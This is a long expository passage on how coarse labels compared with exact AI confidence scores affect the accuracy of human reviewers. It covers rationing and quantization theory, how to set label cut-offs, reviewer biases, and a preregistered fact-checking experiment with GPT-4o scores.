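The 1/K² pattern first came up in the pricing of electricity. A utility can ration scarce power efficiently by ranking every customer according to how much they value supply, but a full ranking is unwieldy. Chao and Wilson (1987), in *Priority Service*, found that several priority classes are enough for most of the efficiency gains, and Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, developed the scheme further. The loss from using K classes shrinks in proportion to 1/K² as K grows. Hoppe, Moldovanu and Ozdenoren (2008), in *Coarse Matching with Incomplete Information*, point out that this result is of little help with very few classes, which is the case that matters for traffic-light labels.

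McAfee's *Coarse Matching* studies how to pair two populations, such as customers and levels of service, when the value of a pair is the product of the two sides' types. It shows that splitting each side into "above average" and "below average" and pairing at random within each class achieves at least half the gain from perfect sorting. If the two populations have the same distribution, the share of the gain that two classes achieve equals the share that two labels capture on a quadratic V, so two labels also capture at least half. The share is 75% for a uniform distribution, as in the table, and 2/π, or about 64%, for a normal one.

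McAfee's proof requires that the density of types doesn't vary too abruptly. Without that condition, the guarantee can fail completely. In one family of distributions with increasingly heavy tails, the share that two classes capture falls towards zero, because a single cut-off that separates the extreme cases at one end lumps everything else together. AI scores that pile up near 0 and 1 can also violate the condition, but this does no harm, because most cases under each label then have nearly the same score.

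*Generalized coarse matching* (Shao, 2016) later derived upper bounds proportional to 1/n² for a much wider set of matching problems. *Mechanism Design with Limited Information*, by Bergemann, Shen and colleagues, considers a seller who can offer only n different quantities. The loss is 1/(24n²) when buyers' valuations are evenly spread. The paper also bounds the loss for every distribution, using the fact that values in a range of width w cannot have a variance above w²/4. The same variance limit applies to the pool of reviewers above. With three labels of equal width, the loss can't exceed 1/36, or 2.8 percentage points, whatever the mix of assessments, and it is 0.9 points when assessments are evenly spread.

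These results all concern problems in which finer sorting always helps. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) gives a bound for persuasion problems in general, including those where the sender wants to mislead. Adding one message to k messages can raise the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its current value. Going from three messages to four could therefore double the payoff, so a small number of messages does not always do nearly as well as a large number. The reassuring figures for AI labels depend on the shape of V.

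The closest match to a reviewer with an AI is in engineering. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) studies someone who combines a noisy observation with a prior probability but can remember only K categories of prior, such as a referee who sorts players by how often they commit fouls. In the paper's numerical example, the observation alone is right 69% of the time, which is close to the 70% search, but it varies continuously in strength. With evenly spread priors and equal costs for the two errors, accuracy works out at 77.7% with two categories, 79.1% with the best three and 80.1% with exact priors. Three categories thus capture about 91% of the gain from adding exact priors to the observation, slightly more than the 1/K² rule gives.

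### Where to put the cut-offs

At the best cut-off between two labels, a case would do equally well under either one. If a case at the cut-off would do better under the upper label, the designer should lower the cut-off. The tangents to V at the two labels' averages also cross at the best cut-off, a condition that Lyu and colleagues and Varshney and Varshney both derive. For the 70% search, the lines 1 − x and 0.7 cross at 0.3, and the lines 0.7 and x cross at 0.7.

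A designer can search for such cut-offs by trial. The Lloyd-Max algorithm, which engineers use to compress signals, starts from any set of labels, calculates their averages, moves each cut-off to the point where the tangents cross, and repeats until nothing changes. It can stop before it finds the best cut-offs. On the quadratic curve, for example, tangents cross halfway between the averages. The three labels used earlier for the ten statements average 0.20, 0.50 and 0.84, so the new cut-offs are 0.35 and 0.67, no statement changes its label, and the algorithm stops. These labels capture 91% of the gain, but grouping 0.10 to 0.40, 0.60 to 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.95 captures 92%. Varshney and Varshney recommend running the algorithm from many starting points. Lyu and colleagues prove that only one set of cut-offs meets the condition if the density of assessments and the curvature of V are both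 log-concave, which implies that each has a single peak.

**Reviewer skill.** If a reviewer's search is right with probability q, the best cut-offs for three labels are 1 − q and q, so better reviewers should see "uncertain" more often. The cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, which lost so much in the first example, would be ideal for a reviewer whose search is right 90% of the time.

A mixed team has to share one display. Suppose half the reviewers have searches that are right 60% of the time and half 80%, and the AI's assessments are evenly spread. The best compromise is to put the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers each group's accuracy by one percentage point compared with cut-offs of its own. Five labels, cut at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, would serve both groups without loss. The loss from sharing cut-offs seems smaller for real fact-checkers. Agarwal and colleagues split their participants by comprehension,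 performance, effort and overconfidence, and calculated separate three-label cut-offs for each group. The predicted improvement was at most half a percentage point. Biased reviewers are a further difficulty because they switch between the AI and their own evidence at the wrong probabilities.

**The distribution of assessments.** If there is a label for every straight piece of V, cutting at the bends loses nothing, so the mix of cases doesn't affect the best cut-offs. It does affect them if there are fewer labels or V is a smooth curve. Lyu and colleagues show, under the same log-concavity condition, that when high assessments become relatively more common, all the best cut-offs move up. When assessments become more concentrated, the cut-offs generally move closer together. Labels should be narrowest where cases are common and V bends sharply. For large K, Varshney and Varshney give a formula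 in which the density of labels is proportional to the cube root of the product of the density of cases and the curvature of V. If assessments near 0.9 are eight times as common as those near 0.5, and V bends equally at both, labels near 0.9 should be half as wide.

**Unequal penalties.** Suppose "yes" means that a scan shows disease, and missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm. V should then be minus the average penalty for errors, instead of accuracy. The average penalty is 4x for always answering "no" and 1 − x for always answering "yes". For readers who rely on their own judgment, and are right 70% of the time on diseased and healthy scans alike, it is 0.3 × 4x + 0.3 × (1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.9x. This line crosses the other two at about 0.10 and 0.37, which are the best cut-offs. Dividing the odds at each of the old cut-offs by four gives the same result.

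If the designer keeps the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, one of the three labels is wasted, because the reader answers "yes" under both the middle and top labels. The middle label implies 0.5, which is high enough for a "yes". If assessments are evenly spread and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per scan is 0.50 with no disclosure, 0.38 with the old cut-offs and 0.36 with the new ones. Showing the full score also gives 0.36, and the designer doesn't need to know the reader's skill or how serious each error is.

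## Theory: when a coarse label beats the full score

Labels can beat exact scores if reviewers misjudge how high the AI's confidence must be before they should act on its score, or if they stop checking once its confidence seems high. This is because V can stop being convex in either case.

### A reviewer who demands too much certainty

Suppose a loan officer has no useful information beyond the AI's probability of repayment, and a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal. The officer should approve at 0.5 or above but approves only at 0.7 or above. Half the applicants have a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.9.

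If the officer sees the exact scores, they refuse the applicants at 0.6 and are right 40% of the time, and they approve those at 0.9 and are right 90% of the time. Their average is 65%. If all the applicants instead carry one label that implies 0.75, the officer approves everyone and is right 75% of the time. An ideal officer would do no better. The applicants at 0.9 score higher than this officer requires for approval, so averaging them with those at 0.6 still gives a score high enough to approve the whole group.

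The officer's accuracy curve is 1 − x when x is below 0.7 and x otherwise, so it falls almost to 30% as x approaches 0.7, then jumps to 70%. The straight line between the curve's points at x = 0.6 and x = 0.9 passes through 65% at x = 0.75, ten points below the curve.

The cut-off matters a great deal. If scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, this officer is right 71% of the time with exact scores and 75% with two labels cut at 0.5, which again matches the ideal. Now take a more reluctant officer, who approves only at 0.8 or above:

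| Display | Probability implied by the upper label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | – | 66% |
| Two labels, cut at 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Two labels, cut at 0.6 | 0.80 | 74% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, this officer refuses everybody. Raising it to 0.6 makes the upper label strong enough for the officer to approve applicants who receive it, but the officer then wrongly refuses those who score between 0.5 and 0.6, so the result is one point worse than the ideal.

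Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, gives a general condition for labels to correct a bias completely. The categories must be safe, meaning the biased person acts correctly on each, and lossless, meaning they keep all the information an unbiased person would have used. For the reluctant officer, a cut at 0.5 is lossless but unsafe, and a cut at 0.6 is safe but loses some of that information. Braghieri also shows that biased updating is hardest to mitigate in the decisions where information would be most valuable to an unbiased person.

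### A reviewer who stops checking

Labels can also help a reviewer who makes no mistakes in reasoning. Suppose a reviewer is right 85% of the time when checking a case, but checks only when the disclosed probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise copies the AI. This is sensible if the reviewer considers a check worth the effort only when it adds at least ten percentage points of accuracy. A check adds exactly ten points at a probability of 0.75, but only five at 0.8.

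Half the cases have a score of 0.6 and half 0.8. The last column of the table subtracts ten points for each check.

| Display | Accuracy | Cases checked | Accuracy minus the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, 0.6 and 0.8 | 82.5% | 50% | 77.5% |
| One label, 0.7 | 85% | 100% | 75% |

The label raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points because the reviewer can no longer tell which cases are safe to skip. The reviewer is worse off, as Blackwell's theorem predicts. For every 100 cases, the employer gets 2.5 more correct decisions for 50 more checks, or 20 checks per extra correct decision. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and who pays for the reviewer's time.

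Pooling stops helping once the AI is more accurate than a reviewer who has checked. If the higher score were 0.88 instead of 0.8, accuracy would be 86.5% with exact scores and 85% with the pooled label. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best display therefore puts everything from 0.15 to 0.85 under one middle label. Compared with showing exact scores, this raises accuracy from 86.25% to 87.25% and the share of cases the reviewer checks from 50% to 70%. No display can do better, because the largest of 1 − x, 0.85 and x is a convex function that is never below V, and its average is also 87.25%.

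Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study the same conflict at the level of the whole AI system in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a human and an AI both look for the best project, and the human puts in less effort when the AI succeeds more often. In a simple case of the model, effort costs are quadratic and the human wants exactly what the employer wants. Working alone, the human always finds the best project. An AI that finds it half the time also halves the human's success rate, so together they find it only 75% of the time, and the employer would do better without the AI.

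Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build. But a better AI is always worth having if the human's goals are far enough from the employer's or if effort depends little on the AI's quality. A label can restore effort more selectively than a worse AI can. In their model, the human chooses effort knowing only how reliable the AI is in general, whereas a label can restore effort on cases near 0.8 without changing it on cases near 0.99. It also keeps the exact scores available for other uses, such as automation. Agarwal and colleagues found that the fall in effort among their fact-checkers was too small to make V non-convex.

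Reading the display takes effort too. In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) consider a well-meaning adviser whose listener may ignore some of the information provided. The adviser doesn't count the listener's cost of processing information, and full disclosure is not optimal in their model. Bloedel and Segal study a similar conflict. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* illustrates it with an online retailer and a consumer who decides which product information to attend to. In Dall'Ara (2024), *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, the receiver's effort determines the probability of taking in the message. The sender wants a particular action and, in the applications, does best by censoring favourable states.

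With this kind of inattention, a reviewer decides whether to look at the display before seeing it, based on how useful it usually is. Accuracy at a score of 0.7 then depends on what the display shows in other cases, so an accuracy curve measured with exact scores may not predict accuracy with labels.

### When the designer knows the reviewer's evidence

The loan officer was easy to help because the designer knew everything the officer knew. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) ask how far the idea extends to reviewers with evidence of their own. For each impression a reviewer might form of a case, they describe the lowest AI score at which the reviewer would approve, rather than using an accuracy curve. The reviewer's beliefs can be wrong in almost any way, provided they rise without jumps with both the AI's score and the reviewer's own evidence. That evidence may overlap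 with the AI's.

A disagreement region is a range of scores where the reviewer and an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would decide differently. For the first loan officer, it runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A label is meant to pool these scores with scores where both would make the right decision.

The paper's first proposition is the familiar benchmark that full disclosure is best for an unbiased reviewer. The second is that when the reviewer is biased and the designer knows the reviewer's private signal, the best policy uses two labels and strictly beats full disclosure.

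Two labels are enough because there are only two decisions. If the designer merges several labels that all lead this reviewer to approve, the reviewer's new belief is an average of beliefs that were all high enough for approval, so the reviewer still approves. This step also assumes that a reviewer's belief under a label is a weighted average, possibly with incorrect weights, of the beliefs they would hold at the exact scores it covers.

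The gain comes from moving the cut-off into the disagreement region. An officer who approves from 0.7 is more confident than approval requires at every score above that, so the designer can extend the upper label at least a little below 0.7 before the officer stops following it. There is a gain only if the bias changes some decisions. If an officer misreads 0.9 as 0.8 but still approves at exactly the right scores, a coarse label can't improve those decisions.

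Sometimes the designer can remove the disagreement region completely by using two labels, one for scores above the ideal cut-off and one for scores below it. This always works for an overly reluctant reviewer who would approve without the AI. The upper label is better news than no information, so the reviewer still approves. The lower label covers only scores at which a reluctant reviewer would refuse anyway. By the same reasoning, the two labels always work for an overly eager reviewer who would refuse without the AI.

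Reviewers who give the AI too much weight are therefore easier to correct than those who give it too little. Someone who overreacts to scores will also follow a label, but someone who heavily discounts them may ignore a label set at the ideal cut-off. The designer then has to settle for a more extreme cut-off, as with the officer who demanded 0.8.

### When the designer does not know it

In most workplaces the designer doesn't know what the reviewer has noticed about a case. Two labels are then no longer guaranteed to beat the full score, even when the reviewer is biased.

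Take the reviewer from the earlier examples whose search is right 70% of the time, and suppose this reviewer slightly overestimates that rate at 72%. The AI's assessments are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right cut-off between the two labels is 0.3 if the search points to "true" and 0.7 if it points to "false". If the system could set the cut-off based on the search result, the reviewer would be right 79% of the time, as often as an ideal reviewer. Without the search result, the system has to use one cut-off for both cases, and the best choice, 0.5, gives 75%. Exact scores give 78.96%, so this biased reviewer loses about four percentage points by switching to two labels.

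The proof fails where the designer merges scores that lead to the same decision. Merging 0.6 with 0.9 is harmless for reviewers whose search points to "true", because they would answer "true" at both scores. Reviewers whose search points to "false" should answer "false" at 0.6 and "true" at 0.9, but they can't tell which score they have from the merged label.

Dreyfuss and Hoong show in their third proposition that the best boundary between two labels is close to the AI-only cut-off, the score at which someone who knew only the score would switch from refusing a loan to approving it. This cut-off is 0.5 if both kinds of error are equally bad, and 0.8 if a bad loan loses four times what a good loan earns.

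Suppose the lower label implies a probability of 0.25 and the upper one 0.75, or odds of 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. An unbiased reviewer with independent evidence follows the labels unless that evidence favours the other answer by more than 3 to 1. The adherence bounds are the two points at which a reviewer's own impression becomes strong enough to override a label. A reviewer whose impression is below the lower bound always refuses, one whose impression is above the upper bound always approves, and one in between follows the label. Overconfidence moves the bounds inwards, so a reviewer who treats evidence of 2 to 1 as 4 to 1 overrides labels that an unbiased reviewer would follow.

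When the designer raises the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.52, cases with scores in between move from the upper label to the lower one, and reviewers within the bounds now refuse them. The bounds also rise, because both labels now imply slightly higher probabilities. As a result, a few reviewers who used to refuse every case now approve those with the upper label, and a few who used to refuse cases with the lower label now approve every case. If only the relabelling mattered, and the reviewers who follow the labels had typical cases, the best cut-off would be the same as the AI-only one.

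Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best cut-off is near this point under two main conditions:

- **Stable adherence.** Moving the cut-off slightly changes few reviewers' willingness to follow the labels, either because the bounds barely move or because few reviewers are near them.
- **Representative followers.** At the AI-only cut-off, approving the cases of reviewers who follow the labels is on average about as worthwhile as approving all cases with that score.

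The best cut-off is closer to the AI-only one when the departures from these conditions are smaller. The proof also requires the expected payoff to be a smooth, concave function of the cut-off, which rules out cases where showing nothing would be best.

Dreyfuss and Hoong think both conditions are realistic, since few people would react differently to cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.52, and those who override a label probably come from both extremes. In their simulations, the best cut-off was usually at or near the AI-only one. But the officer who demands 0.8 badly violates the first condition, ignoring the upper label at a cut-off of 0.5 and always following it at 0.6. If a whole department shares that reluctance, the AI-only cut-off is a poor choice. A designer should check that reviewers follow the labels before relying on the AI-only cut-off.

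### A reviewer who counts the same evidence twice

The main example in Dreyfuss and Hoong is correlation neglect. In the example, two thirds of loan applicants repay. The loan officer reads the same sort of information as the AI but less precisely, so the officer's signal adds nothing once the AI's score is known. Among applicants who repay, and separately among those who don't, the officer's signal and the AI's have a correlation of 0.8, but the officer believes it is zero.

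Suppose the AI's probability for an applicant is 0.6, and the officer's impression alone would imply 0.4. The correct probability is still 0.6, and the officer should approve. But an impression of 0.4 is below the base rate of two thirds, so it lowers the odds of repayment from 2:1 to 2:3, a factor of one third. The officer applies that factor to the AI's odds of 3:2, gets 1:2, and refuses. With this impression, the officer would approve only if the AI's score were at least 0.75, so the disagreement region runs from 0.5 to 0.75.

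If the officer instead sees only one of two labels, split at a score of 0.5, the upper label implies a repayment probability of about 0.88 with these figures, or odds of 7 to 1. Even after dividing those odds by three, the officer gets more than 2 to 1 and approves. The officer overrides the upper label only if their own impression alone would imply a repayment probability below about 0.22, and the lower label only if it would imply one above about 0.89. Few cases are that extreme, so both conditions for the AI-only cut-off nearly hold.

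Labels make some decisions worse. An officer with a very bad impression of an applicant might have approved at an exact score of 0.95 but refuses when the label implies only 0.88. Overall, accuracy is about 84.3% with exact scores and 85.3% with labels, compared with 85.5% for an ideal officer. Labels recover most of the accuracy lost to the bias, though that loss was only about 1.2 percentage points.

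The AI deciding alone would also reach 85.5%. Agarwal and colleagues make this point about any setting where the AI already has all of the human's information. Labels are useful there only if a person has to make the decision. Dreyfuss and Hoong's approach, unlike the accuracy curve, allows for overlapping evidence, but it can't show in general whether labels or scores are better when the reviewer's evidence is unknown. They treat this as an empirical question, and in their experiment loan specialists did better with a yes-or-no signal.

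### Staying silent when the AI is unsure

Reviewers may also follow an AI too closely because they fear blame. A judge who wrongly releases a defendant despite a high risk score may face more criticism than one who makes the same mistake with the AI's support. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra penalty for errors that go against the AI, and shows that the penalty can be severe enough to make any recommendation worse than none. One remedy is to withhold scores in the middle of the range, which contain little information but still push the judge towards one side.

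In one of their examples, the judge and the AI each hold half the evidence, and the AI's risk score is between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose wrongful release and wrongful detention are equally harmful, but the judge treats wrongful release as twice as bad when the score is above 0.5. The judge then releases a defendant who scored above 0.5 only if the combined evidence puts the risk at one third or less, even though the correct limit is one half.

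| Display | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No score | 62.5% |
| Every score | 65.1% |
| Scores only below 0.40 or above 0.60 | 66.0% |
| Every score, judge without fear of blame | 66.7% |

Hiding scores between 0.40 and 0.60 works better than hiding any other band centred on 0.5. A judge who sees no score infers that the AI's risk score is about 0.5, which favours neither decision, so neither carries a penalty. Hiding these scores recovers about half of the loss caused by fear of blame, though it leaves judges without a score in about 41% of cases.

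Designers face a similar choice when a system recommends actions instead of showing scores. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) let the system output "yes", "no" or no recommendation. They derive a rule for designers who have records of unaided decisions and the right answers, but don't know when people will follow the AI. The rule is to recommend the opposite of what people do only where their decisions are wrong often enough that reversing them would help on average. It gives the best guaranteed result if people are at least as likely to follow the AI when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right.

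Their hiring experiment shows how the rule differs from reporting the AI's own best guess. Each of 1,083 participants judged 25 fictional applicants, knowing the role each had applied for, while the algorithm had only each applicant's personality type. Of the applicants with type A, 40% were good, so an algorithm acting alone would reject them all. But unaided participants were right 57% of the time when they hired a type A applicant and 94% of the time when they rejected one. Both kinds of decision were right more than half the time, so with equal penalties for both errors, the rule gives no recommendation for type A.

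The experiment compared other recommendation schemes. Participants were right 69.5% of the time without an algorithm and 76.2% when it always recommended its own best guess. When it made no recommendation for two of the five personality types, accuracy rose to 78.8%. Participants did best, at 81.6%, with an algorithm that always made a recommendation but chose its recommendations for the two roles in which they were unsure. Adding silence to that algorithm gave a statistically indistinguishable 80.1%. Withholding advice helped most here when the advice took no account of what people already knew. None of these schemes showed a score, so the comparison doesn't test how exact probabilities would have performed.

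### Keeping people willing to report

Coarse information can have a further benefit when people have to share what they know. In Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, an AI assistant gives two managers a company forecast, collects a report from each and forwards the reports to both. Each manager knows whether local conditions call for more or less activity, and privately favours a stronger or milder response than the company does. The managers reason correctly, but each can misstate their preferences to influence the other.

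When the forecast is high enough, a manager who favours a mild response gains by claiming to want a strong one. In an invented example, managers all report their preferences honestly only when the forecast they expect is at most 6. If the assistant reveals whether the forecast is 4 or 7, managers who favour a mild response misreport when it is 7. If 4 and 7 are equally likely and the assistant gives both the same label, managers expect 5.5 and report honestly in either case. The company loses some precision in the forecast but learns more from the reports.

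The company benefits from this only when coordination between the managers matters little. When it matters a lot, managers who know each other's preferences accommodate them, which hurts the company. The company then prefers to disclose the full forecast and receive only facts about local conditions. In numerical comparisons, Sinchaisri and Wang also find that full disclosure captures most of the available gains when every manager agrees with the company about the direction of change. The company can sometimes avoid the conflict by releasing the forecast after the managers report.

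## Experiment: the full score against three labels in fact-checking

Theory does not settle whether people decide more accurately with exact scores or with labels, because the accuracy curve of a biased or effort-saving reviewer may or may not be convex. Agarwal and colleagues measured the curve for a large group of fact-checkers in July 2024. They used it to predict people's accuracy with three labels and with no score, then tested the predictions on new participants in September.

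Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, set out the plan in July, including the test for convexity. They fixed the second-stage displays in an amendment dated 20 August, before the September participants had seen any statements.

### The statements

The statements come from *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia articles. Each annotator saw four consecutive sentences or a table from an article and wrote three claims. The third had to be an altered version of one of the first two, for instance with a negation or a different name. A second annotator, who did not know what the first had intended, searched Wikipedia and marked each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle.

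Many claims contain several facts. One true claim names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the author of the original story and three pen names the author used. A fact-checker needs two Wikipedia pages to confirm it. A single wrong name would make the whole claim false, so someone can verify most of a claim and still give the wrong answer.

Agarwal and colleagues started with 78,982 claims. They dropped those that the annotators could not settle, those with language errors, and those that could go out of date, such as claims about someone's age. The language check removed the most, about 33,500. Of the 41,969 claims that remained, 65.4% are true, compared with 59% of the settled claims in the full database. Someone who always answered "true" would therefore be right 65.4% of the time.

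Some of the official answers are wrong. The FEVEROUS annotators' agreement was 0.65 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When Agarwal and colleagues rechecked 50 statements, they disagreed with three answers and found too little evidence to judge another three. If 6% of the answers are wrong, a perfect fact-checker would score 94%. Such errors lower measured accuracy but don't favour any display, because each participant was given randomly drawn statements under every display.

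### The AI and the task

The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers gave it each statement after the words "True or False" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. If it gave 0.60 to "true" and 0.20 to "false", the raw score was 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. They then recalibrated the scores against the official answers. Answering "true" whenever the recalibrated score was above 0.5 would have been right 73.3% of the time, about eight percentage points better than always answering "true".

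Recalibration also removed one way people might have helped. *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes that people can't add value by correcting an AI's miscalibration if the designer has already corrected it. The results may therefore not apply to an organisation that shows raw scores.

Each participant saw a statement, the AI's figure, a link to a Google search and a slider for the probability that the statement was true. A slider position above 0.5 counted as "true". The next screen showed the right answer. Few professionals get feedback this quickly; a loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Participants saw the AI's figure from the start, so they didn't have to form their own opinion first.

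Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win $20 in a lottery, with better odds the more accurate their slider positions were. Reporting their honest beliefs therefore maximised their expected earnings. Someone who thought a statement was 70% likely to be true would have earned less on average by moving the slider to 100% than by setting it at 70%.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and matched them to the US adult population by sex, age and ethnicity. Participants read instructions explaining that the AI was calibrated and stating what share of the statements were true. They then answered comprehension questions and judged five practice statements, which the researchers excluded from the analysis. In July, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, giving 45,030 decisions. In September, 2,000 other people judged 40 each,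 giving 80,000 decisions.

Some participants may have consulted a chatbot of their own. In surveys from around that time, fewer than 10% of Prolific users reported doing so frequently. The answers participants gave without the AI's score were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's, which also suggests this was uncommon.

### Measuring the accuracy curve

In the first stage, all participants saw the exact score for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone. But their accuracy varied considerably with the score, and the accuracy curve, V, describes this variation.

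The researchers estimated V by local linear regression. To estimate accuracy at a score of 0.6, for example, they fitted a straight line to the decisions at scores near 0.6 and took the line's height at 0.6. They did the same at every other score. Too wide a range of nearby scores flattens real bends in the curve, and too narrow a range turns noise into bumps, so they chose the width that best predicted each decision from all the others. To measure the uncertainty, they re-estimated the curve on many resampled versions of the data, allowing for similarities between decisions by the same person or about the same statement.

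The table lists seven points on the curve, including the two (0.33 and 0.69) where participants were exactly as accurate as the AI.

| Disclosed probability (x) | Participants correct, V(x) | AI alone correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.33 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.65 | 67% | 65% |
| 0.69 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

When the AI's score was 0.50, it favoured neither answer, and participants using their own knowledge and searches were right 62% of the time. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI's answer.

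### Is the curve convex?

Between neighbouring rows of the table above, accuracy changes by about −7, −3, +3, +4, +5 and +8 percentage points per 0.1 increase in the score. The slope rises at every step, which fits a convex curve, whose slope never falls from left to right. The curve could still fail to be convex between the seven points.

Agarwal and colleagues formally tested whether the whole curve is convex, using a method from Fang and Seo (2019), *A Projection Framework for Testing Shape Restrictions That Form Convex Cones*. The method finds the convex curve closest to the estimated one and measures the distance between the two. Simulations then show how large this distance would tend to be from sampling noise alone if the true curve were convex. In the fact-checking data, the distance was smaller than about 96% of the simulated ones, so the p-value was 0.96 and the test did not reject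 convexity.

This does not mean that V has a 96% chance of being convex. The test can find evidence against convexity but can't prove it, and with a small, noisy sample it would rarely reject convexity. The result is more informative here because the sample was large and the estimated curve was almost convex. Even so, the test could have missed a bump of one or two points, and the smoothing could have hidden a narrow one.

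Missing a bump of that size would have little effect on overall accuracy. If pooling some scores under one label raised accuracy by two points on a fifth of all statements, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.4 points.

A convex curve also has some theoretical support. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a rational reviewer who decides how much to check after seeing the AI's advice. They prove that when only two answers are possible, the advice never makes the final decision worse on average, provided that the effort of checking equals the expected reduction in some measure of uncertainty. The theorem doesn't cover checks that take a fixed amount of effort, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who stops checking. The participants were also not fully rational, so the theorem makes a convex curve more plausible but doesn't guarantee one.

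### The predictions for three labels

The table shows what participants would see with the best cut-offs, 0.40 and 0.68, and their expected accuracy. The shares of statements are approximate and were worked out from the other figures.

| AI assessment | Probability shown | Share of statements | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 0.24 | 13% | 73% |
| 0.40 up to 0.68 | 0.57 | 33% | 64% |
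| 0.68 and above | 0.81 | 54% | 79% |

The weighted average for three labels is 73.2% before rounding. With no disclosure, everyone sees only the base rate of 0.654, where the curve gives an accuracy of 67.3%. The full score gives 73.5%, the accuracy participants achieved in July. Three labels should capture 5.9 of the 6.2 points that the full score adds, or about 95%. This is more than the 89% for a curve that bends equally everywhere, because the cut-offs fall near the measured curve's two main bends.

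The original plan had four displays, none with three labels. Agarwal and colleagues added a three-label display after the first stage, partly because it would be a harder test of the method. The prediction for three labels concerned a display that no participant had yet used, whereas showing exact scores again would largely repeat the first stage.

### What happened in the second stage

Each September participant judged eight statements under each of five displays, in random order. The instructions introduced a new AI fact-checker at the start of each block of eight. Under two of the displays, the AI decided the statements it was confident about. The table covers the other three displays, with standard errors in percentage points in brackets. The true figure should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time.

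| Display | Predicted from July | Observed in September | Observed, each person's first display only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 67.3% | 68.9% (0.4) | 68.6% (0.8) |
| Three labels | 73.2% | 72.5% (0.4) | 74.3% (0.8) |
| Full score | 73.5% | 72.3% (0.4) | 72.1% (0.9) |

Across all the September decisions, participants were 0.2 percentage points more accurate with three labels than with the full score. This difference could easily be due to chance (standard error 0.5 points, p = 0.72). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 points in favour of the full score to 1.2 points in favour of the labels.

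The predicted loss from using labels, 0.3 points, lies within this interval, but the experiment was too small to confirm a loss of that size. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points, it would have needed about 44,000 participants, roughly 22 times as many. The result does make it unlikely that labels reduced these fact-checkers' accuracy by more than about one point.

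Agarwal and colleagues also measured how far the slider positions were from the right answers, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. The average distance was 0.338 with the full score, 0.339 with three labels and 0.370 with no disclosure. The full score had almost no advantage over the labels here, although in theory full disclosure was the best policy for bringing people's estimates close to the truth. Participants also spent almost exactly as long on each statement with labels as with scores.

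### Only the first display

Judging eight statements with the full score may affect how someone treats the next display, so the researchers planned a second comparison using only the first display each person saw. In this comparison, participants were right 74.3% of the time with three labels and 72.1% of the time with the full score.

This gap of 2.2 points is larger than the one in the main comparison but much less certain. It comes from two separate groups of roughly 400 people, one for each display, with each person judging eight statements. The standard errors of 0.8 and 0.9 points imply a standard error of about 1.2 points for the gap, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.6 points. The data are compatible with both no difference and a substantial advantage for labels.

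If labels were 2.2 points ahead in the first block and 0.2 points ahead overall, they must have been about 0.3 points behind, on average, in the other four blocks. Chance could explain this pattern, or labels might help people most when they are new to the task. An organisation that uses only one display avoids the effects of switching, which is a reason to take the first-display comparison seriously. But its reviewers will judge far more than eight cases, so a benefit limited to beginners would matter little.

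The main comparison is more precise because it uses five times as many decisions and compares each person with themselves. Labels also stayed 0.2 points ahead when the researchers adjusted for differences between people and statements, for the order of the displays, or for the number of statements already judged.

### Where the predictions were wrong

Accuracy with the full score fell from 73.5% in July to 72.3% in September, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). The September participants had more statements to judge, had to switch between displays, and spent about two seconds less on each statement. The drop isn't evidence against the key assumption, that a signal affects accuracy only through the probability it implies, because the display was the same both times.

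To separate such changes from a failure of the assumption, the researchers re-estimated the curve from the September decisions made with exact scores. The new curve implied 72.0% for three labels, close to the observed 72.5%. For no disclosure it implied 66.9%, but participants achieved 68.9% (p = 0.035). The July prediction of 67.3% was also too low (p = 0.022). Changes between the two stages can't explain this miss, because it remained when the curve was estimated from September decisions.

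The likely reason is that, as described earlier, statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people, perhaps because well-documented facts are easier for a model to reproduce and for a person to look up. The prediction for no disclosure leaves these easier statements out because it uses accuracy at a score of about 0.65.

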